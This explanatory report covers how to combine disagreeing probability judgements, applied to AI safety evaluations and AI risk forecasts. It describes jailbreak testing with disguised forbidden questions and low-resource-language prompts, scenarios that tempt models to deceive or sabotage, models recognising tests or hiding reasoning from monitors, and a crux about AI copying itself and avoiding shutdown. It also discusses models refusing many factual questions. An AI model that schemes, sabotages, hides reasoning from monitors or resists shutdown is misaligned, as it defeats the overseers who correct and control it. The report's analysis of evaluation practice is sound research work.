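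Risk estimates often have this structure. Suppose one auditor thinks a safeguard has a 10% chance of failing and a failure has a 50% chance of causing harm. Another auditor reverses the two figures. If harm requires a failure, both put the chance of harm at 5%. But an observer who averages each step separately gets 30% × 30% = 9%, which neither auditor would accept. Linear pooling of the auditors' complete distributions keeps the chance of harm at 5%. It also puts the chance of a failure at 30%, which implies that a failure has a one-in-six chance of causing harm.

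### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

Averages tend to be too cautious when the parties have different evidence, so forecasters sometimes push them towards 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. A common method averages the logarithms of the odds and multiplies the result by a factor greater than one. With two parties, a factor of one would give equal-weight geometric pooling, and a factor of two gives the same result as combining independent evidence with a prior of 50%. If both parties say 70%, a factor of two gives 84%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

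Extremizing pushes the average away from 50%, but evidence moves people away from their prior, which can be in the opposite direction. In the testing example, each evaluator's evidence raised the probability from 10% to 30%. Extremizing by a factor of two lowers the average to 16%, when the right answer is 62%. The relative error is larger for rarer hazards. If the prior is 1% and two evaluators with independent evidence each reach 5%, the same factor gives 0.3%, while their combined evidence gives 22%. Whenever the reports lie between a low prior and 50%, extremizing lowers the probability when the evidence should raise it.

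An observer who knows the prior can correct this by taking the difference in log-odds between each report and the prior, then multiplying the average difference by an extremizing factor. For two evaluators with independent evidence, a factor of two is exact, whatever their prior. If they have seen the same evidence, the right factor is one, and anything higher counts that evidence more than once.

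Overconfidence is another reason to use a smaller factor. Suppose the prior is 50% and evaluators whose evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1 report 16 to 1, which doubles the logarithm of the odds. Tammet and colleagues show that plain geometric pooling is exact for two such evaluators with independent evidence, because averaging halves the logarithm of each report's odds and so undoes the exaggeration. If the evaluators exaggerated more, the observer would have to pull the average back towards 50%.

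Better weights don't remove the need for these corrections. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) has language models bet on their predictions and uses the size of each bet as its weight in a linear or geometric pool. This may give more influence to models with better evidence, but if every model gives 30%, the pooled probability is still 30%. The observer also can't simply multiply the models' evidence, because models with similar training data or designs may make the same mistakes. Tammet and colleagues point out that correcting for a shared prior doesn't correct for this dependence. The factor that worked best on past questions may also fail on new ones if the base rate is different or the forecasters' evidence overlaps more.

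## AI safety evaluations that disagree

Safety evaluations often reach a regulator as short verdicts, such as "the risk is very low". Assessors reach each verdict through a series of steps, from a test to a recommendation, and two competent assessors can disagree at any step. They can also disagree at two steps and still reach the same verdict. The evaluators and developers in the cases below do not apply Mongin's results, so the comparisons with his theorem are this report's interpretation.

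### From a test to a recommendation

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a test called a threat simulation in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). To study the risk of biological weapons, for example, assessors ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with an AI model and some without. They then measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

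Suppose an auditor and a developer study the same simulation, with 50 novices in each group. Four succeed without the model and ten with it, so the model raises the success rate by 12 percentage points. Both assume that real attackers would do as well as the novices.

| | Auditor | Developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt in the next year | 1% | 5% | |
| Added chance of a successful attack | 0.12% | 0.6% | 0.36% |
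| Utility of a release that leads to an attack | −499 | −99 | −299 |
| Expected utility of release | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.08 |

A harmless release has a utility of 1 and no release has a utility of 0. The auditor thinks attacks are rare but terrible, and the developer thinks they are more common but less terrible. Both recommend release, but an observer who averages their probabilities and utilities opposes it. Their agreement is less hollow than the racing developers', because both would still favour release if the auditor's probability were right, though the auditor would oppose it if the developer's were right.

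The two assessors could also have differed at an earlier stage, over how to grade the test. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions, the tasks and the grading. If the graders had also accepted four novices who used the model and completed every step but one, the increase would have been 20 points, and release would have had an expected utility of zero for both assessors. They can settle this difference in measurement by agreeing on a grading rule.

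Assessors can also disagree about what a score is evidence of. One who has seen signs that a model recognises tests will put less trust in a reassuring score than one who hasn't, and sharing that evidence may help them agree. Sharing evidence does less to settle how often people will attempt an attack, since the simulation doesn't measure that and the auditor and the developer draw different inferences from the same data. Even if they agreed on every probability, their values could still differ on how bad an attack would be compared with the benefits of release.

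Some developers write down in advance which capabilities would require them to act. Open Philanthropy notes that such if-then commitments are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, because they apply only once a model meets a threshold. This makes them easier to agree on, but the agreement can be spurious. A company that dislikes pauses and a campaign group that wants one may both accept a commitment to pause, the company because it expects its models to stay below the threshold for years, and the group because it expects a model to cross it within months.

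### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests.

One test measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automated grader scored the answers. The main score measured how well a model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's staff checked a large selection of errors by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader.

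The grader recognised blunt refusals but often gave failing marks to answers that steered the user towards something acceptable. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding a dislike of babies, old people and disabled people from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 passed by refusing, while Opus 4 failed for advising the landlord to use the same lawful criteria for everyone. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models, which biased the comparison against those two. A regulator who had only the scores would have mistaken what was mostly a difference in style for a difference in safety.

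The same score can also have different causes. Some prompts were harmful requests translated into a language with few online texts, such as Guaraní. The Claude models sometimes resisted these prompts, and OpenAI's staff thought this was because the models didn't understand the requests. A later model that learned the language might therefore fail the same test, even if nobody had weakened its safeguards.

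Values can enter as early as the grading. When a prompt asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, both Claude models listed some, including segregation and biased textbooks, and noted that the information was for education. OpenAI counted this as a failure because the prompt was a disguised request for present-day tactics. A history teacher might count it as a good answer. Re-running the test would not settle the disagreement, because it would be about what a model ought to do.

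In the tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one set when they had no access to the web, while OpenAI's models nearly always answered. On short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 as for the Claude models. Suppose that one model answers 30 of 100 questions, another answers all 100, and each gets half of its answers right. If a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, the cautious model scores 15(1 − *c*) and the other scores 50(1 − *c*). The cautious model is better if *c* is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, and the other is better if *c* is less than 1, but the tests don't measure *c*.

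OpenAI also tested models in 13 scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, that tempted them to deceive or to sabotage their work. It ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models on average. But the rates varied so much between scenarios that a few extreme ones could dominate the average. A model that schemes in every run of one scenario and never in the other 12 averages 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes in 7.7% of runs in every scenario. Developers may be able to find and fix the first model's serious weakness, whereas the second model is slightly unreliable in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also reported how many scenarios fell below certain rates.

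VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests, o3 looked better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI's other models looked more concerning. Both companies found that reasoning models resisted misuse better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Each company used its own tests, so this agreement rests on partly separate evidence and deserves more weight than agreement between two runs of the same test. But several of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had devised to break OpenAI's models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

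OpenAI did not try to estimate how likely any of these behaviours were in the real world, so two regulators could accept every result and still disagree about whether any of the six models was safe to release.

### Outside reviewers who share a developer's verdict

Reviews of developers' own risk reports cover more of the chain. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low.

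Anthropic had defended its conclusion with three general claims about Claude Opus 4, and METR accepted them to different degrees.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's response |
|---|---|
| The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Mostly agree |

METR's main concern was that the model could do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down where a monitor could see it. It still considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. The two verdicts therefore rested on largely the same reasons, but METR relied more on the model's incompetence, a reason that will stop holding as models improve. Someone who knew only that both parties had called the risk very low would not know that their agreement was likely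 to break down with a more capable model.

Some of this agreement came from the exchange of evidence. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then revised its report and answered METR's questions, and the published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. As the previous section explained, agreement reached this way is safer than agreement between parties who have not shared their evidence.

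In its 2026 reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, METR accepted Anthropic's verdict on sabotage, but the two had much less common ground. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed.

The gap was wider over the risk that the model could automate scientific research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe from such automation very low. Its models already did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule anything out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's most important question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within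 three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would have given the same answer as if they had all thought it was 1%. The survey therefore couldn't show that the chance was very low, whatever the staff believed. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

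Five of the 16 survey participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them individually and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) explained in a summary of its original review that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also noted that staff could tell from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and that people may feel pressed to give reassuring answers in follow-ups.

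METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests, further information from Anthropic, and months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would likely have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic and METR reached the same verdict for different reasons. This isn't spurious unanimity in Mongin's sense, because their agreement didn't depend on differences in values offsetting differences in beliefs. It isn't complementary ignorance either, since METR had seen most of Anthropic's evidence as well as its own. This overlap affects how a regulator should combine the two verdicts. Suppose both parties started at 2%, the survey halves the odds, and METR's extra evidence divides them by five.

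| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, from the survey alone | 1.0% |
| METR, from all the evidence | 0.2% |
| Linear pool | 0.6% |
| Multiplying the evidence in the two reports | 0.1% |

The right answer is METR's 0.2%. Averaging gives weight to a figure that METR's evidence has superseded, and multiplying counts the survey twice. A regulator can know this only if the reports make clear what evidence each party has seen.

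Months of harmless public use are good evidence that a model was safe to release, but nobody has that evidence on release day. METR's agreement in the spring therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for its verdict in February. This evidence is also missing for any model that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic and METR still disagreed on one point. Anthropic argued that the risk was low for the time being because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this inference, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its overall direction.

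### How verdicts hide their arithmetic

Developers often express each step of an argument in words, which makes it hard to check how the steps combine. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it.

| Source of evidence | Chance of undetected misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
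| Experiments with deliberately harmful training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes actually used | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Whether four such claims together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is what someone who started at 50% would conclude from that source alone. If the four sources are independent, the combined probability is about 0.6%. If they all reflect the same underlying evidence, it stays near 15%.

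The independence of the four claims is doubtful. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the tests of current models are weaker evidence, and so is the good record of earlier models that Anthropic tested in similar ways. Two assessors could accept all four claims but disagree about the conclusion because they disagree about how much the evidence for the claims overlaps.

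In the same report, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", while accepting that the evidence could still support the old rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company several times concedes a criticism without changing its conclusion. Without numbers, it's hard to tell how much those concessions should have changed the conclusion, if at all.

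### A threshold at twice the old pace

The most consequential recent disagreement concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses this threshold if two conditions hold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capability gains in its models twice as fast as those in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI is responsible, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

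In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

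METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But the two organisations disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

By then, METR had carried out a much larger investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the resulting estimates of how fast the scores have risen since October 2025, compared with the preceding year and a half.

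| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. This is a difference of inference, because the same test results support different conclusions depending on which explanation is right.

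In early November, Anthropic said in a document for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it.

These two positions could rest on the same estimate and differ only in how bad they consider each kind of mistake. If we treat the main interval as a probability distribution centred on 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. Someone who thinks a false alarm is as bad as a missed one would wait until that chance passed 50%, and would say "not yet". Someone who thinks a missed alarm is twice as bad would act at 33%, and would treat the threshold as crossed.

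The wording of the threshold allows further disagreement. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 10% above the average, a factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.7. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic merely expects, which makes the threshold easier to cross. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, while the policy covers capabilities overall.

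METR tentatively judged that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. For an increase from 1 to 1.9, that share is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7. This would satisfy the second condition if AI has to explain only most of the doubling, but not if it has to explain all of it.

Other measurements pointed to much larger effects. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, research overall may have sped up by less, because a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computing time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the effect on research from how much more code Anthropic was producing, and noted that colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. The result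 depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If the two are needed in fixed proportions and coding used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the output.

METR's team was not unanimous in its overall judgement. Its members had seen the same internal data and had weeks to discuss it, so private evidence can't explain much of their disagreement. Sharing evidence narrows a dispute only to the extent that people interpret the evidence the same way.

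### What outsiders cannot see

METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

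METR has worked under very different conditions across its reviews. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests itself. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal version of the report.

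| METR's review | Evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, spring 2026 | Details of the staff survey, some monitoring results, written answers | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
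| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data on released and unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

When an outside evaluator relies mostly on the developer's own figures, its agreement with the developer adds little new evidence. The evaluator can find mistakes in the reasoning, as METR did with the survey, but it can't easily discover what the developer has left out or failed to notice. More access makes an evaluator's verdict better informed, but in the November assessment it also left the public with less of the evidence behind the verdict. A regulator that could see the redacted material would be much better placed than one that had to choose between the two organisations' conclusions.

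Unreleased models are an important part of this private evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump in capability and no lasting change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders could reasonably believe in a single jump because they lacked some of the data.

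Computing power is another example. In December 2026, Anthropic said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation used to train its models had typically been too high. Such an error can lead an outsider to badly underestimate how fast research is progressing, even with a perfect measurement of a model's abilities. Suppose that matching a new model with the old methods would take ten times the computation used to train its predecessor. An outsider who thinks Anthropic used five times as much computation for the new model will conclude that better methods contributed a factor of two. If the company really used only twice as much, better methods contributed a factor of five. METR, which could see the internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

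More outside testing won't necessarily close these gaps. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. As tests become less able to distinguish levels of capability, assessors have to rely more on surveys, internal records and judgement, which are harder for outsiders to reproduce.

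Outsiders who can't see the evidence can still learn from how much it changed the minds of those who did. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Suppose two assessors both give a 60% probability that progress has doubled, but one started at 10% and the other at 50%. The evidence multiplied the first assessor's odds by 13.5 and the second's by only 1.5. A converted sceptic's verdict therefore suggests stronger evidence, provided the sceptic's original estimate was reasonable. Mowshowitz, who had expected something like METR's result, changed his mind only slightly and thought that those who were astonished had made a mistake beforehand. Observers can use this kind of information only if they know what each assessor believed before the evaluation, which evaluators seldom publish.

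## AI risk forecasts that disagree

Forecasters regularly publish their beliefs before new evidence arrives, which evaluators seldom do. An observer can therefore check how often the forecasters were right and how much a new report changed their beliefs. But forecasters disagree much more than the evaluators did. In 2023, one group put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 at 20%, and another put it at 0.12%.

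### Collecting and pooling forecasts

In 2023, researchers surveyed AI academics about when machines would outperform people. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out, the median answer was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for full automation of every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the researchers asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which is linear pooling. Averaging can't remove an error that a question's wording causes in everyone's answers.

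From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages. Participants worked first alone, then with members of their own group, and then in mixed teams, before reading another team's arguments in the last stage. The tournament rewarded them both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

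In the results that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument had done little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

Since 2025, the institute has also run LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that answers new questions every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute reports medians for most questions, but it averages the probabilities when people divide 100% among several outcomes. These averages always add up to 100%, whereas medians may not.

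One of the panel's early questions caused trouble because nobody could settle the answer objectively. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, objected that the expected share of panelists choosing a description is not the probability that the description is true. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panelists to call it rapid, would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was a 23% chance that everyone would call it rapid. The institute later corrected the wording, including in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

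Scenario writers don't pool forecasts at all. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might take over its own development during 2027. The writers considered that the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so comparing "2027" with a panel's median means comparing a mode with a median. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, also runs a simulation model. The project's forecasters choose their own settings and publish separate forecasts.

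### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to AI's actual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

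| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, because many individual errors cancelled out. On AI, however, both groups erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% could not produce a probability above 8.6%.

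Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians had not formally validated the result as of October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The leaders of AI companies made more accurate forecasts, though slightly too optimistic ones. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, so they mainly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve.

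In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute compared the answers that 264 panel members gave in 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is like credit cards, 8 like electricity and 9 like agriculture. Both groups' averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters. The gap between the groups roughly halved, as one would expect if some of it came from evidence that has since reached everyone.

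### Why the camps disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half "concerned" about AI risk and half sceptical, to try to find the causes of such disagreement. The 20% and 0.12% at the start of the section come from this project. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither group moved much towards the other. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

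The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point on average. Facts that both sides will learn by 2030 therefore explain little of the disagreement.

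Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would become far more capable than that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the institute asked for the chance of extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group said 40%.

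Much of the disagreement looks like a difference in world view. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence before believing in a sudden catastrophe. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise. The two groups lacked the common prior that Aumann's theorem assumes, so exchanging evidence could not be relied on to bring them to agreement.

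The panel's later risk forecasts separate the speed of AI progress from its consequences. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming that in 2030 AI is still only a capable assistant, and another assuming that it matches or surpasses the best humans.

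| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures give a simple risk model if we ignore the scenarios in between. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, and someone who gives it a 60% chance should put the risk at 6.8%. Even total disagreement about speed would change the answer by at most a factor of five, whereas the two camps in 2023 differed by a factor of more than 160. The comparison is rough because the people and the definitions of catastrophe were different, but it suggests that the speed of progress before 2030 is not the main source of the disagreement.

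Values shouldn't affect an honest forecast of a well-defined event, but they do affect what people conclude from it. The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Yet superforecasters were also more optimistic about AI. In the previous wave, 69.8% of them expected its overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, against 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters may expect greater benefits or mind the harms less, but these answers don't show which. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters associated rapid progress with a ten-year jump in life expectancy. The same scenario also raises the risk of catastrophe fivefold, so two people who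 accept both forecasts may still disagree about whether to pursue rapid progress.

### A median between two camps

A median summarizes answers well when most of them lie near it. Suppose instead that each of the 22 people in the 2023 study had given their group's figure, and that the institute had recruited slightly different numbers from each group.

| Concerned and sceptical participants | Median | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
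|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 20% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| 11 and 11 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 and 12 | 0.12% | 9.2% | 1.3% |

Replacing two of the 22 people changes the median from 20% to 0.12% without any new evidence about AI. With equal numbers in each group, the median is by convention halfway between the two middle answers, a value nobody believes. The averages are more stable, but the linear pool is about six times the geometric one, so a regulator that acts when the risk exceeds 5% would act only if it used the linear pool.

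Recruitment affects other statistics too. In *Dozens of current, former officials …*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents work or have worked for the US Defense Department. The number of people who answered 10% or more depends on whom the organisers asked, and readers can't tell from it how low the other answers were.

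The linear pool at least has a clear meaning here. An observer who thinks that one of the two world views is right, and considers them equally likely, should put the probability of catastrophe at about 10%. The observer should still report the two figures behind the average, since new evidence for either view would change the average a lot. But this interpretation makes the weights a judgement about which camp is right, and the number of people in each camp is a poor guide to that.

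### Weights for events that have never happened

Accurate short-term forecasters in the tournament were no more likely to be in one camp than the other, so their track records don't help in choosing between the camps. The correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero for every risk that the Forecasting Research Institute examined.

The experts look better if we count only the AI questions. An observer could multiply each group's weight by the probability it had given to what happened, as Critch's AI system does with its principals. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four AI outcomes as independent, weights that start equal end up at about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But the outcomes were hardly independent, because all four reflect AI improving faster than expected. If we count them as one typical observation,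 the ratio is only about 2.8 to 1.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Perhaps experts expected technology in general to advance quickly, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate. This record is weak evidence about who understands AI, and weaker evidence about who understands the risk of catastrophe, since the camps of 2023 largely agreed about capabilities.

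Waiting a decade would also do little to settle the disagreement. If each camp spreads its risk evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 97.1% on the concerned view and 99.98% on the sceptical one. An observer who began with equal weights on the two views would then give the sceptical view a weight of 50.7%.

Intermediate events can provide more evidence about which forecasters to trust. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%, so an observer who starts by weighting the two groups equally would favour the experts 9 to 1 after a "yes", but would barely change the weights after a "no". Track records can therefore help an observer decide whom to trust about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe,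 such as how fast AI improves. The observer has to judge the arguments about the last step, because there is no track record for it.

### Forecasters who moved together

In November 2026, two groups of forecasters shortened their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that Sentinel, a group that watches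 for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

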